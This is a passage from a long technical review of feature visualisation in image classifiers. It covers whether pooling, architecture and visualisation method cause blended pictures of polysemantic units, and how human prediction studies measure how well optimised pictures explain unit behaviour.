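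Training InceptionV3 with SoftPool in place of max pooling throughout, with the rest of the design unchanged, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 77.45% to 79.04%. In optimised pictures made with both networks for the classes "broccoli", "nails", "artichoke" and "corn", most of the features looked much the same. With SoftPool, the heads of the nails were better defined, and the artichoke's petals and thorns were easier to tell apart.

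These pictures are unsuitable for studying blending, which was not their purpose. For each class, the researchers picked the ten channels in the last block that responded most to photographs of that class and maximised all ten together. If one of those channels responded to both corn and something unrelated, the other nine would push the image towards corn. The procedure also made the gradient weaker farther from the centre of the image, which discourages patchworks in both networks. The comparison used only one trained copy of each network, so the small differences could be due to chance in training.

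The SoftPool experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing pooling alone, but it did not measure blending. No known experiment has done both, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could train the same network several times with each type of pooling, then ask judges to count the blended single-position pictures among randomly drawn units, without telling them which network each picture came from.

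The experiment could also be done without further training. Stergiou and colleagues swapped the pooling in networks that were already trained, and accuracy stayed about the same. In DenseNet-161, which has five pooling layers, it rose from 77.65% to 78.12%. Visualising the same units before and after such a swap would show how pooling affects the optimisation when the learned weights are fixed. If the blends stayed the same, any effect of pooling would have to come from how it changes what networks learn.

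### Blends in networks with almost no pooling

ResNets provide some evidence that pooling isn't necessary for the blending. Stergiou and colleagues note that the ResNets in their study have only one pooling layer that they could replace, right after the first convolution. The channels there represent edges and patches of colour, so pooling them can't lose the positions of ears or snouts. The later reductions in size come from strided convolutions. ResNets also average each channel over the whole image before computing the class scores, but only after the last convolutional layer.

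Networks don't need repeated pooling to develop units that respond to several classes, or to give blended pictures of them. Hesse and colleagues found that channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a 50-layer ResNet gives a picture with parts of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The units of DINOv2, a vision transformer, also respond to unrelated things. A standard vision transformer has no local pooling between its layers. It cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them through learned weights. Pooling could still make blends more common or more scrambled in AlexNet and InceptionV1, which pool repeatedly.

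*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) compared the 19-layer VGG, which pools repeatedly, with a 50-layer ResNet. The study examined how much an image can change without lowering a unit's activation, an idea taken from neuroscience, and did not look for mixtures of classes. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall, a property called phase invariance. A classic explanation is that each complex cell pools the responses of several simple cells, each of which responds most strongly when the bands are in a different place.

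The researchers first simulated such a cell. Its response stayed above 80% of the maximum for every placement of the bands, but one placement produced a slightly stronger response than the rest because the pooling was slightly uneven. Ordinary activation maximisation found that placement in four of six runs. Pooling over alternatives can therefore produce a clean picture instead of a blend, and that picture leaves out most of the patterns the unit responds to.

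To find the different images that strongly activate a unit, one study optimised several images at once for the unit at a single position, and rewarded the set for the difference between its two most similar members. In conv3_1, a fairly early layer of VGG, this made the images at least twice as different from one another, and up to 100 times for some units, while the average activation stayed above 90% of its maximum. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated far less variation. Both copies have the same pooling layers, so this tolerance also requires trained weights that make use of the pooling.

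Some VGG units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. The test for this was to optimise an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that every crop of it would activate the unit. In a comparable range of layers, almost no ResNet units passed, and ResNet units tolerated less variation overall.

VGG's extra pooling could explain the difference, but so could the size of the networks' first filters, their normalisation, their depth, or the fact that ResNet adds each block's input to its output. The result also concerns textures and simple shapes in low and intermediate layers. A unit's sensitivity to the position of a stripe is little evidence of whether a later unit responds to both dogs and cars.

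In the same experiments, a VGG unit that responded to a circular shape with rays gave a clear picture when the researchers optimised a single position. When they maximised the average activation over all positions in the channel, the image looked like a field of slanted edges with no circle. Someone comparing networks only by whole-channel pictures could therefore mistake a difference in how well shapes tile the image for a difference in what the units detect.

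### Comparing architectures by eye

Most other comparisons between architectures rely on one person or team looking at pictures from several networks. *Feature Visualization I* covers InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and the 50-layer ResNet, and examines whether the parallel filters in the Inception designs cause the usual progression from patterns to objects to jumbles. It shows only 8 to 16 channels per layer, but these are mostly the first in numerical order rather than hand-picked.

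ResNet, which has no parallel filters, followed the same progression, and the pictures from its last layer were as jumbled as those from the other two networks. The last two blocks of InceptionV1 gave more coherent pictures, including recognisable snakes and birds' faces, than those of the deeper InceptionV3. The article gives no counts or ratings, and all the pictures maximise whole channels, so some of the jumbled ones may be patchworks. This weak evidence suggests that late layers can produce jumbled pictures without parallel filters or any other feature peculiar to one of these designs.

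Mahendran and Vedaldi compared AlexNet with the 16-layer VGG and with VGG-M, which resembles AlexNet but has more filters and smaller strides. Patterns became complex more gradually in the 16-layer VGG. Those in conv5 of AlexNet and VGG-M looked about as complex as those in the tenth and eleventh of its 13 convolutional layers, and its last two convolutional layers produced more complex patterns still. Comparing the "fifth layer" of different networks is therefore risky. If blends become more common as patterns become more complex, a shallow network could appear to blend more just because its fifth layer is nearer the end.

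Visualisations of class units, such as "black swan" and "cheeseburger", were fragmented and scrambled in AlexNet, VGG-M and the 16-layer VGG. They were sharper in VGG-M than in AlexNet, and in the 16-layer VGG they tended to show larger objects, with whole areas of feathers or of a frog's rough skin. The architecture changed the size and sharpness of the fragments but did not produce mixtures of classes, since all the fragments came from the labelled class.

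AlexNet and VGG-M contain normalisation layers, which rescale each response according to the responses around it, and the 16-layer VGG doesn't. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that this difference explains both the strongly saturated colours in the pictures of VGG's hidden units and the washed-out colours in those of its class units. The missing layers could have opposite effects at different depths, but Mahendran and Vedaldi did not train a VGG with normalisation to check. Nothing in their results connects normalisation with mixtures of classes.

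### Width, activation functions and transformers

The theory of superposition predicts that, for the same set of features, a narrower layer (one with fewer channels) should have more channels that each represent several features. Consistent with this, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that units in narrow networks such as the 18-layer ResNet tended to be more polysemantic. The paper suggests that these networks may have too few units to keep their concepts apart.

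The 18-layer ResNet has 512 channels in its last stage, while the 50-layer version has 2,048 for the same thousand ImageNet classes. But the 18-layer network is also shallower and less accurate, and it uses a different type of block. Isolating the effect of width would require training versions of a single network that differ only in the number of channels.

The same paper found that a ResNet had clearer units than a vision transformer, and suggests that the activation function explains the difference. After a ReLU, a high value usually goes with one specific pattern of input. Transformers often use other functions, which leave more freedom to spread a concept over many units. This agrees with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which features lined up with single units much more when the hidden units had a ReLU. For real networks the explanation remains a conjecture, because a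 ResNet and a transformer also differ in nearly every other way, including how they combine information from different parts of the image.

Replacing the activation function in one of these designs and retraining it would be a fairer test. In the paper, adding a training penalty that favours sparse activity, where only a few units respond strongly to any given image, made units more specific, less polysemantic and less redundant. Training, as well as architecture, can therefore change how many unrelated things a network's units respond to.

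## How the visualisation method adds or separates mixtures

Networks with different architectures also have different weights, so comparing them is a less direct test of whether the optimisation causes the blending than keeping one network fixed and changing only the visualisation method. If a new method produces separate, coherent pictures for a unit whose old picture was a blend, that is evidence that the old method caused at least some of the blending. But most methods that produce coherent pictures rely on an image prior, which can also remove a mixture that the unit does respond to.

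### Starting from an average photograph

The multifaceted algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues mainly changes the starting image. Ordinary activation maximisation starts from noise, which doesn't settle whether a "bell pepper" picture should show a red pepper or a green one. The researchers expected a starting image from a single facet to keep different areas of the picture from developing towards different facets. For a class unit in CaffeNet, the steps are:

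1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record each image's code, meaning its 4,096 responses in fc7.
2. Shorten each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
3. Place the images on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until they settle.
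5. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average image.

For a hidden unit, the method uses the photographs that activate the unit most instead of photographs of the class, and it takes the codes from the unit's own layer. In conv3, for instance, a code is the list of responses of all 384 channels at one position.

Starting the visualisation from an average of 15 photographs, a blur with a general layout and colour scheme, worked better than starting from a single photograph or an average of 50, 100 or 200. From these averages, the "bell pepper" unit produced a red pepper on a white background in one picture and green peppers on the plant in another. The "grocery store" unit produced shopfronts, a scene with a cashier and rows of produce. The network's top labels for two of the produce pictures were "custard apple"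 and "fig", with "grocery store" second. A single picture with fruit and a shopfront could therefore look like a blend of classes, even though both belong to one label.

The starting image also adds content. Optimising the "milk can" unit from noise, with a bias towards the centre of the image, produced a can with no setting. Starting instead from an average of photographs, in which a blurry brown surface was visible, produced a can on a table. The table is weak evidence about what the unit responds to, since the photographs had already supplied its colour and position.

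Nguyen and colleagues' second technique, a bias towards the centre, was meant to reduce repeated fragments. A gradient step can raise the activation of the "ostrich" unit by strengthening an ostrich already in the picture or by starting another head elsewhere, and the gradient combines both changes. The optimisation therefore began with heavy smoothing, which tends to give one blurry object, and later concentrated the changes near the centre. The pictures had far fewer duplicates, although a single object was not guaranteed. The technique makes a patchwork of separate objects less likely, but it can't separate a hybrid in which parts of two classes form one object.

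### Between two facets

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a starting image that mixes two facets leads to a mixed picture. They took two random photographs of the same class from different clusters, made eight intermediate images by fading one into the other, and ran the optimisation from each of the ten images.

For "ostrich", one photograph showed a large head against a blue sky and the other showed ostriches at a distance on a grassy plain. Each finished picture resembled one of these scenes, and none combined them. Even when it started from an unaltered photograph, the optimisation redrew the birds and produced more than one, rather than just sharpening the photograph.

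The "fishing reel" unit was less predictable. The photographs showed a fisherman against water and a fish on grass, and most of the resulting pictures resembled one or the other. But the first two starting images, including the unaltered photograph of the fisherman, produced a close-up of a reel. In the fish pictures, the optimisation added more fish instead of reels.

For "bell pepper", the photographs showed a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one, but the optimisation produced a whole pepper with inconsistent colouring. The researchers offer three possible reasons. The facets share skin and colour, so the starting image may not give enough direction. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. Or whole peppers may be so common in training that the optimisation reaches them from a wider range of starting images.

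In these examples, the facets behave like separate peaks, and an image between two peaks usually moves towards one of them. This supports the idea that noise produces mixtures by letting different areas of the image develop towards different peaks. However, the test covered only three class units, and each pair of photographs had the same label. It did not include a hidden unit that responds to both dogs and cars.

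### Hidden units that return to the same picture

For some hidden units in fc6 and fc7, such as those with the turtle and scuba diver or the yellow dog and bathtub, the starting image made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues also tried penalising any picture whose fc7 code moved away from that of the average image, but this did not improve the results in preliminary experiments.

They give two explanations for these amalgams, and both could be true. One is that the clusters were impure. If a cluster contains turtles and divers, their average has traces of both, and the optimisation may strengthen both. More clusters, or a different objective, might then separate them. The other is that the units are truly mixed, or represent an abstract concept, because the network uses them to recognise many different classes.

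Impure clusters are unlikely to explain the dog with the bathtub, because it appeared even when the optimisation started from a photocopier or a truck. The interpolation test suggests that a mixed starting image can produce an unmixed picture, at least for class units. The mixture is therefore more likely to come from what the unit responds to. But a unit that adds evidence for a dog to evidence for a bathtub would give the same picture from every starting image, so the result doesn't show that the unit represents a single concept.

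Deconvolution (Zeiler and Fergus's projection method) and layer-wise relevance propagation did not distinguish between the explanations. Deconvolution was too noisy, and relevance propagation marked outlines that fit either a shared shape or separate detectors. Even a perfect heat map would leave the question open, because it shows which pixels of one photograph contributed to the activation but not which feature the network detected there. It also doesn't show what the optimisation would do with several such features at once, which is the subject of the impure-cluster explanation. Comparing the contributions of earlier units, as Hesse and colleagues did for ResNet channels, is better suited to separating these cases.

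### Rewarding differences between pictures

The extra term in *Feature Visualization* that rewards differences between several pictures of one unit, called a diversity term, needs no photographs. It compares the pictures through their Gram matrices, a tool from artistic style transfer. For a chosen layer, entry $G_{i,j}$ is the response of channel $i$ times the response of channel $j$, summed over all positions. The diversity term is

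$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two of the pictures and $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a matrix as one long list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Since the term has a minus sign, maximising it makes the pictures less similar.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for the dimples of golf balls and one for the seams of tennis balls, and each picture has four positions:

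| Picture | Dimple responses | Seam responses | Gram matrix | Similarity to the golf picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf balls | [2, 0, 2, 0] | [0, 0, 0, 0] | 8, 0 / 0, 0 | 1 |
| Tennis balls | [0, 0, 0, 0] | [2, 0, 2, 0] | 0, 0 / 0, 8 | 0 |
| One of each, side by side | [2, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 2, 0] | 4, 0 / 0, 4 | 0.71 |
| Hybrid with dimples and seams | [2, 0, 0, 0] | [2, 0, 0, 0] | 4, 4 / 4, 4 | 0.5 |

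Moving the golf balls to other positions would leave the matrix unchanged, so the term doesn't reward rearrangement. With two pictures, it favours one of golf balls and one of tennis balls, which have a similarity of 0. A third picture has similarities of 1 and 0 to the first two if it repeats the golf balls, and 0.5 and 0.5 if it is a hybrid. Both pairs add up to 1, so the term scores a hybrid the same as a second picture of golf balls alone.

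The term therefore rewards pictures for differing, whether or not they separate the mixture, which helps to explain why the pictures of the ball unit 5a:9 didn't separate the types of ball cleanly. The term also sometimes adds unrelated eyes, which could have a similar cause. In the two-channel example, a third channel for eyes would make it easy to lower the similarity, provided that adding eyes reduced the activation only slightly.

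The published examples are hidden units, so this method has at least been tried where blends occur. Besides the fur unit, the ball unit and 4e:55, they include 4a:97, which gave four different curved patterns. These results can show that an ordinary picture was incomplete, but the number of facets and the boundaries between them depend on how many pictures the researcher requests and how the term measures difference. In a later survey, Nguyen and colleagues also ask how different two pictures should be and how to measure that difference.

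### Restricting detail but not content

Image priors differ in how much they determine. A weak prior may only make the texture more natural, while a strong one can determine which objects appear. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, use a fairly weak one. Their method, called MACO, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images such as those in ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

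$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the waves back into pixels, and $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. The researchers fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The constraint also prevents a failure they saw when they used the method of *Feature Visualization* on a vision transformer, which produced pictures with far more fine detail than photographs have. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

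The fixed magnitudes determine how much coarse and fine detail the picture has, but hardly limit which objects it can show. A dog, a car and a mixture of the two could all have similar magnitudes. MACO also has no step that separates facets, so it is unlikely to turn a mixture into a clean picture of one class. Fel and colleagues did apply it to intermediate units, and show pictures of individual channels from four blocks of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. However, their numerical scores cover only class units, and they did not test whether MACO made the pictures of hidden units more or less mixed.

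Another approach changes the gradient and leaves the image unrestricted. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) softens the ReLU and max pooling during the backward calculation only, so the network's scores stay the same. An ordinary ReLU passes the whole gradient if its input is positive and none if it is negative. A soft version multiplies the gradient by a value between 0 and 1, such as $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $z$ is the ReLU's input and $\tau$ controls the softness. In the earlier two-pixel example, the ascent got stuck at $(0.1, 0.5)$ because the weighted sum was −0.3. With $\tau = 0.6$, the paper's setting, about 31% of the gradient gets through and the image can change.

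Ten steps of this ascent towards the "ostrich" class, with no image prior, added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches. Ordinary gradients usually gave noisy changes in the same number of steps. The blend of an ostrich with the photograph's original content is deliberate here.

The researchers tested only class scores and left hidden units to future work. The softer gradient makes weak evidence visible, so for a hidden unit it might produce a blend where ordinary gradient ascent gives a clean picture. In the earlier construction $\max(D, B) = B + \mathrm{ReLU}(D - B)$, with $D = 0.2$ for the dog and $B = 0.1$ for the ball, the ordinary gradient is nonzero only for the dog. With the softened gate, the gradients are about 0.57 for the dog and 0.43 for the ball, so both develop at first.

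### Matching the statistics of real patches

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image whose responses in selected layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than one that maximises a unit's activation. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

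The comparison sorts both sets of responses and pairs them by rank. Suppose a channel's responses are [5, 1, 3, 0] for the generated image and [2, 0, 0, 1] for a reference patch. The largest generated response, 5, is paired with the largest reference response, 2, and pairing the rest in order gives the targets [2, 0, 1, 0]. The mean squared difference is $(9 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.5$, and the optimisation changes the image to reduce it. This difference depends on how many responses are strong, regardless of their positions. An image that repeats a dog's eye everywhere would have too many strong eye responses, so this method discourages the repetition that activation maximisation rewards.

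With several references, the method averages their sorted responses into one target, which could create a new blend. For example, a unit might respond to both dogs and cars. The sorted responses of a fur channel might be [0, 0, 4, 4] for a dog patch and [0, 0, 0, 0] for a car patch, while those of a car-window channel are the opposite. Both channels then get the target [0, 0, 2, 2], which corresponds to moderate amounts of fur and car window in the same picture, although neither patch contained both. Görgün and colleagues also tried choosing the references by cluster. This should reduce the problem if each cluster contains only one kind of image, much as in the multifaceted algorithm.

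A second part of VITAL removes context. Many of the top patches for a unit that detects a bird's beak may contain grass, so channels for grass would be active in the references even if the unit ignores them. VITAL therefore multiplies each response by its relevance to the unit, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation. In an example from a 50-layer ResNet, one channel responded to an animal's ears and another to the background, but only the ears were relevant to the target unit. The weighting can remove grass that appears alongside a beak, but it should not remove a car from the picture of a unit that responds to cars and dogs, because the car raises the unit's activation.

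On three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, VITAL's class pictures were easier to recognise than those from MACO and the method of *Feature Visualization*, which often repeated the same pattern. All of the methods, including VITAL, had difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. Görgün and colleagues also used VITAL to make pictures of intermediate units. These pictures mainly summarise the top patches, so a coherent picture does not independently confirm what the dataset examples show. Both can miss types of image that activate the unit less strongly.

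### Searching only among realistic images

A generator network restricts the picture more tightly. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced this approach, and the survey by Nguyen and colleagues explains how it works. The researchers first trained a generator $G$ to convert the 4,096 responses of CaffeNet's fc6 layer back into the image that produced them. The training also rewarded realistic images. They then froze the generator and searched for the code $h$ whose image most activates the chosen unit:

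$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

The gradient passes from the unit to the image and on through the generator to the code. Adjusting one number in the code changes many pixels at once, so the picture develops as a whole instead of pixel by pixel. The penalty $R$ keeps the code small.

The class pictures had more natural colours and more coherent objects than earlier ones, but they varied little and resembled the nine photographs that most activated each unit. A follow-up method increased the variety by adding a little noise at every step and a learned prior on the code. Another technique activated two units together, and pairing a bird unit first with an "apron" unit and then with a "candles" unit gave two distinct pictures of birds. Because this technique deliberately adds a second class, it can show how much the bird may vary, but not which other objects the bird unit responds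 to by itself.

A generator can separate a unit's facets when the unit responds to several alternatives, because a realistic image of one alternative already scores well. But if a unit responds most to a combination, such as cat eyes on a car, and the generator can only draw cats and cars separately, the search will return one of them and hide the combination. The generator may also add a familiar setting that has no effect on the unit. For units in fc6, the prior is not independent of the unit, because the generator's code is modelled on that same layer.

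A learned prior alone doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture. Gale and colleagues used one in the naming test described earlier, and the images of most hidden units still weren't clean.

### Using a text prompt

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, and many of them follow a text prompt. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimises the prompt so that the resulting image strongly activates part of a classifier. The prompt need not consist of real words, because the diffusion model converts words into lists of numbers that the method can adjust directly. The paper applies the method to class scores and hidden features and includes a user study. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a related method that searches for actual words instead.

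Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the independent evidence on hidden features in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, which compares these methods with their own. They used an intermediate layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They mainly targeted features found by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

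On one such feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. An image that barely activates a feature can't show what the feature responds to, however coherent the image looks. DiffExplainer did better, with an average activation of 15.3 over 100 random features, but its images often showed different things from the dataset examples and the other methods' images. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the prompt, because many internal features are hard to express in words. They were promoting their own method, and the DEXTER result is a single example, so the comparison doesn't show how these methods would perform on hidden units in general.

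When a visualisation is made by optimising a text-to-image prompt, the coherence of the picture is also a poor guide to what a unit detects, because the model can place almost any two objects in a plausible scene. If a unit responds separately to dogs and cars, the optimised prompt might produce a natural-looking picture of a dog in a car, which would look like a single concept.

### Guiding diffusion by activation

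The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, EnergyDPS, needs no prompt. At each step of the diffusion process, the diffusion model predicts the finished image. EnergyDPS runs this prediction through the network under study and calculates how to change the image to raise the target's activation. It then adds a small change in that direction and continues removing noise. Ideally, the finished images follow the distribution

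$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, $a(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. The method draws varied samples from this distribution instead of looking for the single most activating image.

Whether the samples show a mixture depends on $\beta$ as well as on the unit. Take the earlier example of a unit whose activation rises by 3 for a dog's face and by 2 for a ball, and suppose that photographs rarely show both:

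| Content | Share of photographs | Activation | Share of samples, $\beta = 1$ | Share of samples, $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.9% | 0 | 28.5% | below 0.1% |
| Dog's face only | 10% | 3 | 64.4% | 19.8% |
| Ball only | 1% | 2 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Both | 0.1% | 5 | 4.8% | 80.0% |

Most samples show a dog alone when guidance is weak, so a set of four could easily contain no ball, whereas most show both the dog and the ball when guidance is strong. The unit is the same in both cases, so neither result alone shows that it responds to each object separately.

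Zhou and colleagues tuned the guidance to bring activations close to those of the four most activating photographs. For 100 random dictionary features, EnergyDPS and MACO reached similar average activations (16.2 and 16.5). EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO, and people also rated its pictures as clearer. However, a diffusion prior makes images look natural, so higher image quality isn't evidence that the pictures describe the features more accurately.

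Zhou and colleagues' most useful result on blended pictures comes from a smaller test comparing single units with dictionary features. They used EnergyDPS to make four pictures for each of 100 randomly chosen units and 100 randomly chosen features. GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, scored each set from 1 to 4 for how clearly it showed a shared concept. The units averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90. 28% of the units scored above the threshold of 2.5, compared with 74% of the features.

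The same prior therefore did not make most single units look coherent. If it had imposed a clear subject on every target, the two groups should have scored about the same. The difference suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from the units, which agrees with the evidence for polysemantic units in other networks. The result doesn't show that 72% of the units mix classes, because a low score can also mean that the pictures showed an indistinct texture, and the test relied on a single AI rater.

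The researchers also compared several methods on one of the units. Its top four photographs showed different kinds of things, and the pictures from MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS varied drastically and often looked like textures. Choosing the most coherent picture would misrepresent such a unit.

### What the prior can change

Zhou and colleagues ran two further experiments that show how much a picture can change while the network stays the same. In one, they replaced their diffusion model with another trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The image-quality score for the same dictionary features fell from 0.58 to 0.48, although a second quality measure hardly changed. They conclude that the pictures must be understood relative to the chosen prior. They do not report how often faces appeared in pictures of features unrelated to faces, which would have measured the distortion more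 directly.

The other experiment guided the diffusion with both a feature's activation and a description of a great white shark under water. CLIP scored how well each picture matched the description, and this score rose from 4 to 41 across four pictures. The content changed considerably, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different images can therefore activate the same feature about equally. Checking that a coherent picture reaches a high activation is necessary, but it doesn't show that the visible subject caused the activation.

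The level of activation also affects what appears. EnergyDPS pictures of one feature showed green, court-like surfaces with lines at low activations, usually without a clear ball. At high activations they consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the high-activation pictures would conclude that the feature detects tennis balls and miss its weaker response to courts. Stronger guidance made the picture cleaner in this example, but more mixed in the calculation with the dog and the ball. The effect depends on whether one object alone can produce the highest activation or the combination produces more.

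## Whether the pictures predict a unit's behaviour

A picture can look coherent and still describe a unit badly, so researchers need a test that doesn't depend on how the picture looks. One option is to show people the picture and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. If they have learned from the picture what activates the unit, they should be able to do this.

### Choosing between two photographs

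*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such test on hidden units. Participants saw two sets of nine reference images, one on each side of a screen. One set strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, and the other activated it as little as possible. Two new photographs from ImageNet appeared between the sets, one from each extreme of the channel's responses. Participants had to pick the one that activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were photographs in some trials and optimised pictures in others, made with the method of *Feature Visualization* and its diversity term.

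Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels from all nine blocks. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised pictures and in 92% with photographs, and they answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people, 13 of them without expertise. In the same set-up, participants scored 72% with optimised pictures and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image, they scored 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. The first experiment included nine channels hand-picked as easy to interpret, and scores on these were at most slightly higher.

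The pictures of hidden units therefore contain usable information. How much is less certain, because the score for optimised pictures was ten points lower in the second experiment, while the score for photographs hardly changed. Photographs could be said to have an unfair advantage as references, since the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to describe how a unit behaves on natural images.

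People in the two-choice test could use shared colours and textures, which the naming test of Gale and colleagues excluded. They reported relying on colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, and matching a pattern is easier than naming it. These differences help explain why their scores seem hard to reconcile with the naming test, in which people rarely saw a common object in the pictures of an AlexNet hidden unit.

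A high score is also weak evidence of why a picture is blended. Someone who sees parts of a dog and a car in a picture will choose a photograph of a dog over one of a bookshelf, and that choice is correct whichever explanation of the blend is true.

### Correct answers without understanding

Participants can also succeed by elimination. If all the weakly activating reference images show corn and one of the test photographs does too, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit detects. To measure how much this matters, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, and left the rest of the test unchanged.

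People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a 50-layer ResNet and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the original test, people had scored 83% on the ResNet and 80% on the transformer. Relative to the new baselines, the transformer ranks higher, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet.

The control shows that 50% is too low a baseline when people can see weakly activating images, and that the right baseline differs between networks. But it used photographs, and nobody has published the equivalent for optimised pictures, so simply subtracting ten points from their scores would be wrong.

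### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

The scores that Colin and colleagues re-examined come from a much larger study of hidden units, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Zimmermann and colleagues ran the two-choice test on nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They drew 84 units at random from each network and showed each unit to 30 people. They analysed 76,000 responses from online workers who passed the quality checks.

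Scores with photographs were around 80% for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest design. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve interpretability. Photographs were more useful than optimised pictures in every network that the researchers tested with both. They left out optimised pictures for the vision transformers because they found no method they trusted for making them.

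For the other networks, the researchers set the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit, using the largest value at which the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph did. The low scores are therefore unlikely to be due only to settings chosen for InceptionV1. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples scored significantly higher with optimised pictures than the ordinary ResNet, but photographs were still far more helpful.

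The researchers also made the task slightly harder by replacing the most and least activating test photographs with ones from less extreme parts of each unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the unit strongly, with only about 12,000 images in a training set of 1.2 million activating it more. But scores for the two ResNets tested dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised pictures.

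The task could have been unfair if the less extreme photographs triggered a different kind of response. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they considered the comparison fair. But a unit with several facets can also have a single peak, since dogs and cars can produce overlapping ranges of activation. AlexNet's turtle-and-diver unit had bells and trucks further down its ranking, and a person who had studied only the turtle would have had trouble with those photographs.

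### Differences between layers and between units

Scores depend little on depth. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people did well in most blocks of InceptionV1, and only the lowest (3a) and the highest (5b) seemed slightly harder. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no substantial relation between depth and score in most networks. The exceptions were two networks trained with CLIP, which uses images paired with text. Their later layers were easier to interpret than their earlier ones. Blends are more common in later layers, so scores should generally fall with depth if blending made the pictures much less useful for this task.

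None of these studies sorted units by how many facets they had. Borowski and colleagues looked through the hard channels afterwards and had the impression that diverse reference images were one cause of difficulty. For one channel in block 4d, four of ten people chose correctly with optimised pictures, while nine did with photographs. A channel in 5b gave the opposite result. Easy channels tended to show clear shapes or object parts. These observations are weak evidence because each channel had only ten responses.

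Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers have therefore looked for automatic substitutes, including the simulated version of the task in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). According to Colin and colleagues, a later automated study found that differences between networks came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret, which it linked to superposition.

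Researchers should now be able to test the effect of facets directly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes computed scores for how clear and how polysemantic a unit's examples look. These scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. Researchers could use such a score to select units with one facet and units with several, then compare how well optimised pictures predict the units' behaviour in each group.

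### Causes and correlations

The main argument for optimised pictures is that they show what causes a unit to activate, whereas photographs show only what correlates with its activation. For example, one channel's top photographs all contained both a dog and a tennis ball, so they could not show whether the channel responded to the dog, the ball or both.

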